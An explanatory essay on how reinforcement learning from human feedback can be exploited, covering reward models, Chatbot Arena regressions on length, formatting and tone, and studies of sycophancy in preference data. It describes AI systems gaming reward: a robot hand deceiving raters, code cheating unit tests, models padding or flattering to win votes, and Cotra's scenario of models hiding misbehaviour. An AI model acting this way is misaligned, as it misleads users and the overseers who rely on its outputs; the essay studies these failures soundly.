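# Length, formatting and flattery: which exploits of human approval show up in aggregate data, and which stay hidden

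## How human approval becomes a reward, and why its exploits were called invisible

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of the models' outputs. Developers use it when nobody can write the goal as a formula, such as giving a helpful answer or writing a good summary. They show people two outputs, ask which is better, and train the model to produce more of the kind people choose. GPT-4, Claude and Llama 2-Chat were all trained with some version of RLHF.

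The method's weakness is that it rewards approval, which an answer can win without being any better. The answer can be needlessly long, break everything into bulleted lists, sound surer than the facts allow, or agree with whatever the user already thinks. An approval exploit is any feature like these that raises approval without making the answer better for the person who asked. Several writers on AI safety have argued that such exploits are invisible, and therefore unusually dangerous, because the people who could catch them are the same people they fool. This argument conflates several different ways of failing to see something. To distinguish them, we need to follow a single human choice all the way into the finished model.

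### From a choice to a score

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern that later work follows, in which one model learns what people want and another learns to do it.

The process starts with a rater, who is anyone who judges model outputs, such as a paid annotator, a voter on a public website, or a user pressing thumbs-up. The rater sees two outputs for the same task and picks one. In the 2017 experiments, the outputs were short video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. For text, they might be two candidate summaries, as in OpenAI's later *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. The resulting records, called preference data, show which output the rater picked but not why.

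Developers then fit a reward model to these records. It is a neural network that takes a question and an answer and returns one number, the score. (In DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback*, the companion post to the 2017 paper, it goes by the name "reward predictor".) The usual bridge between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, give the standard form, which for answers A and B with scores r(A) and r(B) comes to:

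P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the gap is 1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and the formula gives a probability of 1/1.37, or 73 per cent, that a rater picks A. With no gap the probability is 50 per cent, and with a gap of 2 it is about 88. To fit the model, developers start with the raters' choices and look for the scores that make those choices most probable. If 73 raters out of 100 pick A, those scores lie about one point apart. Adding ten points to both scores would leave the probability unchanged, because the model uses only the difference.

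A reward model computes a score from an answer's text, so the patterns it learned from pairs that raters compared also affect the scores of answers no rater has read. If longer answers won more often in the preference data, extra length will tend to raise a new answer's score, whether or not raters chose the earlier answers for their length.

In the last step, the developers train the policy, which is the language model itself. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This loop is attractive because it needs no human. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated figure that learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a rater's time, while the policy practised for about 70 simulated hours. Across their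 tasks, Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on about 0.1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the reward model supplied the reward for the rest without human review.

### Fooling the rater and fooling the reward model

A policy therefore has two targets to exploit, though people often speak as if there were one. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates them by distinguishing three quantities: what the developers actually want, such as a correct answer; what a human rater approves, usually in a hurry; and the score that the policy trains on, which only imitates the rater.

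A policy exploits the reward model when its answer scores high but a person shown the answer would not like it. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models favoured answers heavy with jargon or vague claims far more than human judges did. The policy exploits the rater instead when the person really does approve of an answer that the developers don't want.

Showing high-scoring answers to new raters can help distinguish a flaw in the reward model from a weakness in human judgment. If the new raters reject the answers, the reward model is at fault, and finding this out took no special knowledge of the subject. If they approve, either the answers are good or the new raters share the original raters' weakness, and asking more raters of the same kind will not settle which.

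Wen and colleagues regard exploits of the reward model as easier and less harmful than exploits of human raters. They are less harmful because a person who recognises a bad output can reject it. They are easier because the policy trains directly on the reward model's score and never receives the human's verdict during that training. Exploiting the raters takes more steps: their weakness leaves a trace in their choices, the reward model fits that trace, the policy learns to produce whatever the reward model now scores highly, and the result must then work on real people. Wen and colleagues hypothesised that this can happen and tested it on human raters, using tasks with known correct answers.

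### The argument for invisibility

The standard early example is a robot hand in the 2017 experiments that was supposed to grasp an object. Raters judged it from video, and the policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object so that the hand appeared to be holding it. OpenAI presented this as an example of policies that "trick the evaluators". It was an exploit of the rater in the strict sense, because the raters did prefer those clips and the reward model was fitted correctly.

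A program can cheat on a unit test, a small automatic check that a piece of code returns the right output, by including a line that returns the expected value whenever it receives the test's input. The program passes without doing the calculation, but anyone who opens the file can read that line. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, counts reward hacking (scoring well on the measure without doing the task) among the "easily detectable" problems that developers can train away. But when an answer cheats a human rater, the rater is satisfied, and the records show a win that looks the same as a win by a good answer.

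Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, gave the general reason to worry in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that trial and error is a powerful way to reach any goal whose progress can be measured quickly. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep what works. It is harder to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because there is no quick way to measure success. Machine learning widens this gap because it can try vastly more strategies than a person could, and it will improve whatever people measure. The measures then gradually stop reflecting what they were meant to track. A police force that must reduce complaints can end up suppressing them, while the public reports feeling more secure. Christiano warns that "there may not be any discrete point where consensus recognizes" that things have gone wrong.

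Ajeya Cotra described the same worry as an imbalance of skill. In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021), she imagined an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can set interviews and work trials, but any capable adult can see what the child wants to hear. Some applicants are what she calls Sycophants, who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term. Her example of an AI Sycophant is a financial adviser that puts clients into Ponzi schemes because the reported returns look wonderful. Humans may find out later and give such actions low ratings. Cotra thought this correction could produce either an honest model or one that hides its misbehavior better, and if it hides it well enough, "it's not clear how we'd tell the difference".

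Her longer essay of the following year, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, considers the obvious fixes, such as hiring more thoughtful raters and giving them longer to think. She expected these to help with everyday misbehaviour, and even to remove every fault that developers can understand and test for. But a sufficiently capable model trained for reward would then have an incentive to manipulate the more thoughtful raters, using whatever errors they still make. Better judgment would change which deceptions are rewarded, but the incentive to deceive would remain unless the training data contained no case in which the model could tell that deceit earns more reward.

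The essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* starts from the observation that most technology improves because people try a design, look at what went wrong, and change it. It argues that RLHF hides problems instead of exposing them, and that engineers cannot iterate on problems they cannot see. If that is right, training on human approval breaks the process engineers would normally use to fix its faults.

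The arguments from Christiano and Cotra are about systems a good deal more capable than the people judging them, and neither author claims that every exploit is hidden from the start. Christiano says outright that for a while people will cope by recognising the problems and improving the measures, as researchers did with the robot hand. The careful version of the claim is therefore a prediction about what happens as models become more capable than their raters. The looser version, that exploits of human approval are invisible as such, rests on the further assumption that if the rater did not notice an exploit, nobody could.

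The comparison with the unit test hides that step. The answer remains along with the rater's satisfaction, and anyone can read it, but a reader may have nothing to check it against. A line of code that returns a memorised value looks like cheating to anybody who reads code, while a false statement in good prose looks much like a true one. Developers and public rating sites also hold large collections of answers with the votes on them, and a computer can count the words, lists and compliments in every answer. The argument relies on a single rater, who had neither the collections nor the counts.

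### Three levels of visibility

Suppose a user asks which city lies further west, Los Angeles or Reno, Nevada. The right answer is Reno, by about a degree and a half of longitude, because the coast of California slants to the south-east. A plain reply would say so in one sentence. Here are three replies that try for something extra:

- "What a wonderfully sharp question! Only someone with a real feel for geography would think to ask it. The answer is Reno."
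- A correct reply under a heading, with "Reno" in bold, a bulleted list giving the longitude of each city, and a closing paragraph that says Reno again.
- "Los Angeles. It sits on the Pacific coast, whereas Reno is well inland, on the far side of the Sierra Nevada."

Flattery is visible to the rater in a single answer, meaning that the rater could point to the flattering sentence if asked. It can still do harm, because some raters will enjoy it and vote for it anyway.

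A rater who prefers a heavily formatted reply will probably say that it was clearer, and may be right. Suppose that over many questions raters choose the formatted reply over the plain one 55 per cent of the time. A hundred votes are too few to establish this preference, because chance alone commonly moves the share by five points in either direction. With ten thousand votes, chance moves it by only about half a point, so a 55 per cent share would be strong evidence of a preference. Such a preference is detectable in aggregate, meaning that statistics over many ratings or scores reveal it even though a single answer does not. An analyst can detect it without knowing the correct answers to the questions, but it is harder to tell whether raters preferred the formatting itself or the formatted replies also had better content.

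The reply that says Los Angeles reaches a false conclusion from true supporting statements. It is short, unformatted and polite, so counting stylistic features would not reveal the error. Most people share the same mistaken idea of the geography, so more votes would probably only make the majority for Los Angeles look firmer. Cotra gives a similar example, in which the Catholic Church trains a model in the 1400s and the model earns more reward by concealing that the Earth goes round the Sun. Polling more of the clergy would not have helped. Exposing this kind of error takes an answer key, meaning knowledge of the correct answers that does not come from the raters under study, such as an atlas for the Reno question.

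Many questions have no reference answer to check against. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) contrasts Go with health advice. AlphaGo Zero probably makes moves that top players could not reliably recognise as good, but nobody has to rely on their opinion, because the game ends in a win or a loss. Health advice has no such signal. One remedy that Cotra endorsed is to have non-experts supervise the training and to keep real experts, and any data from them, entirely out of it, so that the experts can check the result independently. The experts in effect supply the missing reference answers, so the check works only as far as they are right.

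An exploit can move between these levels. A rater from Reno would catch the wrong reply at once. The robot hand's trick also changed level. Raters could not see the gap between the hand and the object from the original camera angle, but because the scene was a simulation, the computer held the exact position of both, which could serve as an answer key. OpenAI fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines into the scene so that raters could judge depth, which made the trick visible in a single clip.

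## Regressions on human votes: length, formatting and positive tone

Chatbot Arena is a public website where anyone can type a question, read answers from two AI models side by side, and vote for the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and it turns the votes into a leaderboard that AI companies follow closely. The group that runs it was first called LMSYS, then LMArena, and is now called Arena. The voters are unpaid, have no answer key, and don't have to read carefully, so if length and bullet points can win approval, their votes should show it.

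On LMSYS's leaderboard, GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's small models, shared a rank with much larger ones, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users' experience suggested. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* tested whether the style of the answers could explain this, using a method it named style control.

### One coefficient per model, one per style feature

The leaderboard already used the Bradley-Terry model, but it gives each AI model a single score for all of its answers, whereas a reward model scores each answer.

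To estimate those scores, LMSYS writes each battle (one question, two answers, one vote) as a row of numbers. The outcome is 1 if the left-hand answer won and 0 if it lost. Each row has a column for every model on the site, with +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for the rest. A logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, then gives each model a coefficient, β, using the values that make the recorded votes most probable.

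Style control adds four more columns. The first is the answer's length in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The other three count headers, list items and pieces of bold text, all of which models produce with Markdown, a simple notation that chat sites display as formatting. For each feature the column holds the difference between the two answers divided by their sum:

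(feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

The division keeps the difference in proportion. An answer of 520 tokens is barely longer than one of 500, and the formula gives 20/1020, or about 0.02. An answer of 40 tokens is twice as long as one of 20, and the formula gives 20/60, or about 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. LMSYS then rescales each column so that the coefficients of different features are comparable, and fits everything together:

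P(left wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_left − β_right + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

Here the z's are the four style differences in that battle, and the γ's are the style coefficients, which are the same for every model.

Because the regression fits the model coefficients (β) and the style coefficients (γ) together, the β's estimate how the models would compare if their answers matched on all four features. Suppose Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o-mini meet a thousand times. The gap between their β's depends mostly on their results against each other and against every other model. If GPT-4o-mini does better than usual in the battles where it wrote more than usual, the regression attributes the difference to the γ for length.

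LMSYS took the idea from an earlier benchmark, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, by Dubois and colleagues, in which an automatic judge rather than a person compares the answers. That benchmark also adds a length term to a regression, but computes it differently. As LMSYS describes it, the benchmark divides the length difference by the standard deviation of such differences (a measure of their spread), then takes the hyperbolic tangent of the result. The hyperbolic tangent levels off for large values, so once one answer is much longer than the other, extra length hardly changes the term. A gap of 20 tokens counts the same between two short answers as between two long ones, which the Arena's formula avoids.

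### What the 2024 votes rewarded

LMSYS ran the regression three times, with different style columns each time, and got these coefficients:

| Style columns included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

The size of the effect implied by the length coefficient of 0.249 depends on the rescaling, which LMSYS does not define. The usual choice is to divide each column by its standard deviation. If LMSYS did that, then between two equally strong models with the same formatting, an answer with a length advantage of one standard deviation would win with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−0.249)), or about 56 per cent. An advantage of two standard deviations would raise this to 62 per cent. With all else equal, an advantage of one standard deviation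 in lists would give a probability of just under 51 per cent.

A preference of that size is detectable in aggregate, and LMSYS needed only the votes and a count of tokens to find it.

The formatting coefficients are much larger when the regression leaves out length. Adding length reduces the coefficient for lists from 0.111 to 0.031 and the one for bold from 0.056 to 0.019, while adding formatting to a regression on length hardly changes the length coefficient. Long answers tend to have more lists, headers and bold text, so a regression without length attributes part of the preference for long answers to formatting. This explains most of the apparent preference for lists.

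That does not quite rule out heavy formatting as an exploit. As published, the formula gives a value of 1 whether an answer has one list item or twenty, as long as the other answer has none. It therefore captures whether only one of the two answers has a list much better than it captures how excessive that list is.

Even so, the adjustment moved several models a long way on the leaderboard:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
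|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

These jumps look more dramatic than the coefficients, partly because the models' scores were close together. Five models shared sixth place before the adjustment, so a modest change in score could move a model past many others. Ranks also changed on the site's harder prompts, not just on easy questions, where style might be all that separates two correct answers. On the harder prompts, GPT-4o-mini fell from 4 to 11 and Grok-2-mini from 5 to 13, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 14 to 7. ChatGPT-4o-latest kept first place in both rankings, so these four features alone don't explain its position.

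### Cheerful answers and emoji

Newer models on the site soon began to sound more excited, so in April 2025 LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the regression with a count of emoji and a label for tone. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash assigned the labels, from "very negative" to "very positive", with instructions to judge only the chatbot's manner and ignore what the user had written.

Length still had the largest coefficient, 0.238, close to the 2024 figure although many of the models were new. A very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.029 and a positive one 0.015, while neutral (−0.026) and negative (−0.043) tones counted against an answer. Cheerfulness therefore mattered about as much as headers and far less than length. When LMArena dropped length and formatting from the regression, the coefficient for a very positive tone rose to 0.042, presumably because cheerful answers also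 tend to be longer and more heavily formatted. Lists had looked so important in 2024 for the same reason.

The raw win rates are more striking. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time and negative ones 78 per cent. These percentages are not adjusted for anything else, though, so they include any advantage in length or ability that the more positive models had. Oddly, very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65 per cent of the time and neutral ones 54 per cent. Arena attributes this to users who type things like "Roast me" and prefer the chatbot that does it.

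LMArena's specimen of a "negative" reply shows how hard it is to separate tone from substance. The user asks how many sisters Sally has, given that she has three brothers and each brother has two sisters. The chatbot begins by telling the user that they needn't have said Sally is a girl, then concludes that she has seven sisters. She has one. If that reply lost its battle, the voter may have disliked the tone or may simply have been able to count. (The tone labels also leave open whether a reply agreed with the user, which is a separate matter from whether it was cheerful.)

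The coefficient for emoji in the 2025 figures was, surprisingly, slightly negative, at −0.0039. On the same assumption about scaling, that would lower the chance of winning an even contest by a tenth of a percentage point. Surge AI, which sells human data to AI developers and so has an interest in the dispute, makes the common charge that the easiest way to climb the leaderboard is to write more, format aggressively and add emoji. LMArena's figures strongly support the claim about length, weakly support the one about formatting, and do not support the one about emoji.

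Both could be partly right. A classifier that looks for enthusiasm will probably treat a string of emoji as a sign of it, so the tone labels may account for votes that emoji helped to win. LMArena's two published regressions include those labels, so they show only that emoji add nothing once tone is known, not that voters don't care about emoji.

### The Llama 4 Maverick case

The best-known example of a model tuned for these votes is Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which Meta entered on the leaderboard. In an April 2025 statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised "to optimize for human preference". They promised to test the publicly released version too, and changed their policies. According to Surge AI, the tuned model responded to the question "what time is it?" with bulleted options,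 bold text and emoji, and never simply answered it.

When LMArena controlled for style, tone and emoji together, Maverick-Experimental and xAI's Grok-3 dropped in the ranking, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. Maverick's fall would be expected if Meta had tuned the model to write in a way that voters reward, and it means that measurable style accounts for part of the model's success. But the regression would have treated a model that picked up the style by accident the same way, and it could not have revealed that Meta's entry differed from the model the public could download. The operators addressed that difference with a rule in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, which as of April 2026 restricts the leaderboard to models that are generally available to the public.

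### The controls on the leaderboards

Style control began as an experiment but has since become the usual way of ranking text models on the site. Arena's *FAQ* describes it as an extension of the Bradley-Terry model, and LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a page on a third-party tracking site, lists the style-controlled ranking as the default view of the text leaderboard in late October 2026. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without the adjustment.

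According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the operators noticed in August 2025 that style affects votes differently on the search leaderboard, which covers models that look things up on the web. They made the unadjusted ranking the default there while they studied why. This is evidence against treating the length coefficient as a fixed fact about human taste. A single γ is an average over all kinds of question, and people may favor longer answers when planning a holiday but shorter ones when they want a quick fact.

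In May 2026 Arena added two controls unrelated to style. It had begun turning some ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through, and voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. If the site assigns the sides at random, the left-hand advantage is a voter error, because position does not affect an answer's quality. The company advantage is harder to interpret, because a model from the same company may continue the conversation more smoothly.

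Scale AI, which sells data and evaluations to AI developers, runs a rival leaderboard, SEAL Showdown. It collects votes in its own chat application, where users occasionally see a second model's answer next to the one from the model they are already using. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) specifies three style controls: the differences between the two answers in token count, number of Markdown elements and loading time. The regression also adjusts for any advantage the model already in the conversation has.

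Scale AI's users, like the Arena's, favoured longer and more heavily formatted answers. The left-hand answer won 20 per cent of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other, and 67 per cent when it was 2,000 tokens longer. (Some of the remaining votes were ties.) Surge AI blames the Arena's results on anonymous people who skim for two seconds and click. But Scale AI's users had verified accounts, and 89 per cent of them had been to college. This makes it harder to blame the preference on the kind of people who vote, though it doesn't prove that Scale AI's users read carefully.

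With all three controls on, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a wordy model, fell from first place to fourth, and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first. OpenAI's o3 gained four places when Scale AI controlled for formatting alone. Through the interface Scale AI used, o3 often answered without Markdown, so it had probably been losing votes because of how its answers looked.

Preference also rose with loading time, which is the strangest of the three effects because one would expect people to dislike waiting. Scale AI suggests that users subconsciously take a delay as a sign that the model is thinking harder, but concedes that a factor missing from its regression could explain the pattern, a caveat that also applies to length.

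### Longer answers may also be better answers

LMSYS, which runs the leaderboard, raises the main objection to reading these coefficients as evidence of exploits. Its analysis is observational. Nobody assigned lengths to answers at random, so length may be correlated with something else that voters have good reason to like (a confounder). In LMSYS's example, one model writes out its steps on a reasoning question, which makes the answer longer but also more likely to be correct and easier to check.

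A regression on length can show a clear preference for long answers among voters who are indifferent to length. Suppose such voters choose an answer with worked steps over one without them 70 per cent of the time. Suppose also that in 100 battles between answers of different lengths, only the longer answer has worked steps in 60, only the shorter one does in 20, and the two are alike in the other 20. The longer answer would then win 42 of the first group, 6 of the second and 10 of the third, or 58 in all.

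The model coefficients do not remove this problem. They account for the possibility that better models write more, but one model's longer answers may also be its better answers. In the 2024 figures, the coefficient for lists shrank by almost three-quarters once the regression included length. The coefficient for length might have shrunk in the same way if LMSYS had been able to add a measure of thoroughness.

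If so, style control overcorrects and penalises models for work that voters were right to value. This probably happens with loading time on SEAL Showdown. Some Claude models can spend extra time reasoning before they answer, which Scale AI found helped on difficult prompts. Because the extra reasoning also makes them slower, their relative ranking falls under style control, even though they may have earned some of the credit they lose.

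The regressions are strong evidence that length predicts approval. They don't show whether the extra length helped anyone, which determines whether it counts as an exploit. More votes of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't separate useful length from padding. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials. Experiments that rewrite an answer to change one feature at a time address this problem most directly.

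Arena has since gone further and argued that rewarding style is not a mistake, because communicating well is part of a chatbot's purpose. That seems right, though incomplete. A heading that helps a reader find the relevant paragraph improves the answer, even if the facts stay the same. On this view, the danger is a polished answer that hides an error, and the remedy is to check for errors directly.

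Arena has therefore built a ranking that gives factual accuracy a weight of 25 per cent and human votes the rest. Software picks out the checkable claims in a sample of battles, AI agents search the web to estimate how likely each claim is to be true, and the answer with the higher average wins on factuality. Users have to switch the ranking on in a menu of corrections, according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (July 2026). After labelling more than two million claims, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between a model's popularity and its accuracy. Because AI systems do the checking, the labels will contain mistakes. Still, a correlation that weak makes it risky to assume that whatever wins votes is better, at least if better means more accurate.

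The clearest case of people voting for something worthless comes from the site's search section. *Search Arena* (Miroyan et al., 2026) found that the number of citations in an answer influences which answer users prefer, even when the cited material does not directly support the claims. This is harder to excuse than a preference for long answers, which may be more thorough, because a citation that fails to support its claim gives the reader false assurance. Counting citations would have been enough to reveal the preference, but discovering that some citations did not support the claims required comparing the two.

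## Agreement and flattery in human preference data

A short program can count the words, list items or citations in an answer, but measuring agreement requires someone to work out what the user believes and judge whether the answer goes along with it. Users often imply their beliefs without stating them, so this takes a careful reading of their messages. Few people would do this by hand for tens of thousands of answers, so researchers use another language model, and its mistakes add errors to the measurement.

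Agreement is often the right response. An assistant should agree with a user who says that Reno is further west than Los Angeles, but agreeing with a user who says the opposite would be sycophancy. If the preferred answers in a dataset agree with users more than the rejected ones do, the raters may like agreement for its own sake, or the users may have been right. To tell which, an analyst needs a second label that records whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The best-known early study did not use such a label.

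### Matching the user's views

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies. They randomly sampled 15,000 pairs and had GPT-4 compare the replies in each on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness, humor and structure. One feature was how well a reply agreed with the beliefs, biases and preferences the user had stated, and another was how well it agreed with those the user had only implied. They scored each comparison +1 if reply A had more of the feature, −1 if reply B did, and 0 if the two were alike.

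A logistic regression like the one used for style control then estimated how each feature affected the crowdworkers' choices, but its inputs were a language model's judgments rather than counts like those LMSYS used. The regression was also Bayesian, which means it started by assuming that each effect was probably close to zero and equally likely to be positive or negative, and moved away from that assumption only as far as the data warranted.

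The regression predicted the crowdworkers' choice on 71.3 per cent of held-out pairs. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data reached about 72 per cent. So 23 crude labels predicted these raters' choices almost as well as a large network that read the full text.

No single feature changed a reply's chance of winning an even contest by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs had one of the largest effects. In the Arena regression, a length advantage of one standard deviation had about the same effect, if LMSYS scaled its columns in the usual way. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to win.

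Sharma and colleagues refitted the regression six times, leaving out a different sixth of the data each time, and then again with individual features removed. Matching the user's beliefs remained among the strongest predictors in every run, though in some runs an authoritative tone was a better predictor. Removing a feature gives some idea of how much a missing variable could distort the results, but it can't account for variables that nobody measured, such as length. The closest of the 23 questions was about which reply was more concise.

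The bigger problem is that the agreement label doesn't separate flattery from meeting a user's needs. If a user mentions being vegetarian and asks for a dinner recipe, a lentil recipe agrees better with their stated preferences than a chicken one, and a rater who picks it has rewarded competence. The regression holds truthfulness and relevance fixed, as far as GPT-4 could judge them, but it pools cases like this with cases where the reply went along with a user who was wrong. The study shows that raters favoured replies that matched the user's views, but it doesn't measure how often those replies should have matched them.

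### Advice, where there may be no right answer

Many of the questions people ask chatbots have no answer to look up. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who left bags of rubbish on a tree branch because a park had no bins, and asked whether that was wrong. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable". A human reply said that the park expects visitors to take their rubbish home.

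Cheng and colleagues call this social sycophancy and define it as excessive preservation of the user's "face", the sociologist Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to maintain around others. They had GPT-4o label answers for several behaviours that protect face, including emotional validation, hedged and indirect language, advice that changes nothing (take a breath, talk it over), and acceptance of the user's framing of the problem. Because most of these questions have no correct answer, they compared the models' answers with people's. Across eight models, 76 per cent of answers offered emotional validation, compared with 22 per cent of human answers to the same questions.

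They then applied the labels to preference data, using 1,404 requests for advice from three datasets. The preferred answers contained significantly more emotional validation and indirect language than the rejected ones, but were no more likely to give advice that changed nothing or to accept the user's framing. Some of the extra validation and indirectness may be ordinary tact, which people can reasonably prefer.

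A later version of the work covered four datasets and again found more social sycophancy in the preferred answers. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) note in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that the differences were statistically significant (unlikely to arise by chance alone) but small. Such small differences don't readily explain why models validate users more than three times as often as people do. Either training amplifies the raters' preference, or the models learned much of the habit elsewhere.

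### Warranted and unwarranted agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta supplied the missing label in October 2026. They reserve "sycophancy" for inappropriate agreement, validating a claim, preference or self-assessment when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Their grader, a language model with detailed instructions, works in two steps.

The method first sorts each claim the user makes into one of seven classes: valid, partially valid, invalid (evidence refutes it), unsupported (e.g. turmeric cures arthritis), contested (e.g. remote work is more productive), religious or value-based, or unverifiable (e.g. my boss yelled at me today). It then rates how agreeable the answer is on a seven-step scale from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation), with neutral replies and omissions in the middle. The class and the rating together give a yes-or-no flag.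 Failing to challenge a claim that needs correction counts as inappropriate agreement, and strongly challenging a valid claim counts as inappropriate pushback.

To test the grader, three of the researchers labelled 299 exchanges and discussed the cases where they differed. The grader matched their majority verdict on 275, or 92 per cent. In all 24 errors, the grader flagged inappropriate agreement where the majority had not. It also matched 92.9 per cent of the labels that five experts had settled for a further 99 examples.

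The researchers then sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept those in which the user had made at least one claim. That left 41,783 graded examples: 18,060 from HH-RLHF, 12,759 from Chatbot Arena and 10,964 from Community Alignment. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose one of four answers, and pairing each chosen answer with the answers it beat produced 32,891 pairs.

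| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The gap is the first percentage minus the third. Ties are the most common result in every dataset, which makes the gaps smaller. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59 per cent of the time in both HH-RLHF and the Arena, and about 52 per cent in Community Alignment. Unlike the Arena's own regressions, these raw figures don't adjust for length or for the possibility that the more agreeable answer came from the better model.

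### Where the averages mislead

On those totals, HH-RLHF looks slightly more prone to reward flattery than the Arena. Dividing the pairs by the kind of claim the user made gives a different picture (all figures are gaps in points, and a dash marks a group too small to report):

| The user's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
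| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unsupported, about the user's own character or abilities | – | – | −7.7 |

Raters in HH-RLHF strongly prefer agreement when the user is right, but this preference nearly disappears when the user makes an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. Arena voters prefer agreement most strongly for those invalid claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters mostly reward agreement where it is appropriate, which describes HH-RLHF well but is too favorable a summary of the Arena data.

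The Arena's +23.4 needs careful interpretation. The study reports groups with as few as about a hundred comparisons. In a group that size, with half the pairs tied, chance commonly moves the gap by seven points in either direction. That is too small to explain the Arena's result, but it could account for all of Community Alignment's −2.3, so the true gap there may be zero. The study also appears to classify each conversation by its least valid claim and under every subject it touches, so the false claim in a conversation about morals may be about something else. If the false claim is a moral one, a voter who prefers the agreeable answer may disagree with the grader about right and wrong.

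The grader also judged how open each user seemed to criticism. Raters generally preferred agreement more strongly when the user seemed defensive. For valid claims in the Arena, the gap was +21.8 with users who wanted no argument and +13.4 with users who invited one. When Arena users made an invalid claim but seemed open to correction, the gap was −3.5, slightly in favour of answers that resisted them.

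The flag for inappropriate agreement gives the most direct test. The preferred answer was more likely than the rejected one to carry the flag by only 2.3 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in the Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. These gaps are small partly because, in at least four pairs out of five, both answers were flagged or neither was, so raters could not choose between them on this basis. In the Arena, only the preferred answer was flagged in 10.9 per cent of pairs, and only the rejected one in 8.8 per cent. When exactly one answer was flagged, voters therefore chose it about 55 per cent of the time. The share was about 58 per cent in HH-RLHF and 50 per cent in Community Alignment. A policy that agreed inappropriately when its rival did not would win slightly more often than it lost with the raters in HH-RLHF and the Arena.

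A policy would lose far more by contradicting people who were right. When only one of two answers in the Arena pushed back inappropriately, voters rejected that answer about three times in four. This is sensible of voters, and it makes agreement the safer choice for a policy that is uncertain of the facts.

### Two readings

Human feedback may teach models to flatter because raters prefer agreement, the reward model learns that preference, and training strengthens it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this mechanism, and the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 can also be cited as evidence for it. Shapira and colleagues separate agreement in general from agreement with a false belief. In their analysis, what matters is whether the reward model scores agreement above correction when the user is wrong, and the overall gap of +10.6 in HH-RLHF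 does not establish that.

But even sensible ratings could produce that result. If most users in a dataset are right and raters reward answers that agree with those users, a reward model may learn that agreement is good in general and also reward agreement with users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. The policy would then be exploiting the reward model, even if no rater had been fooled.

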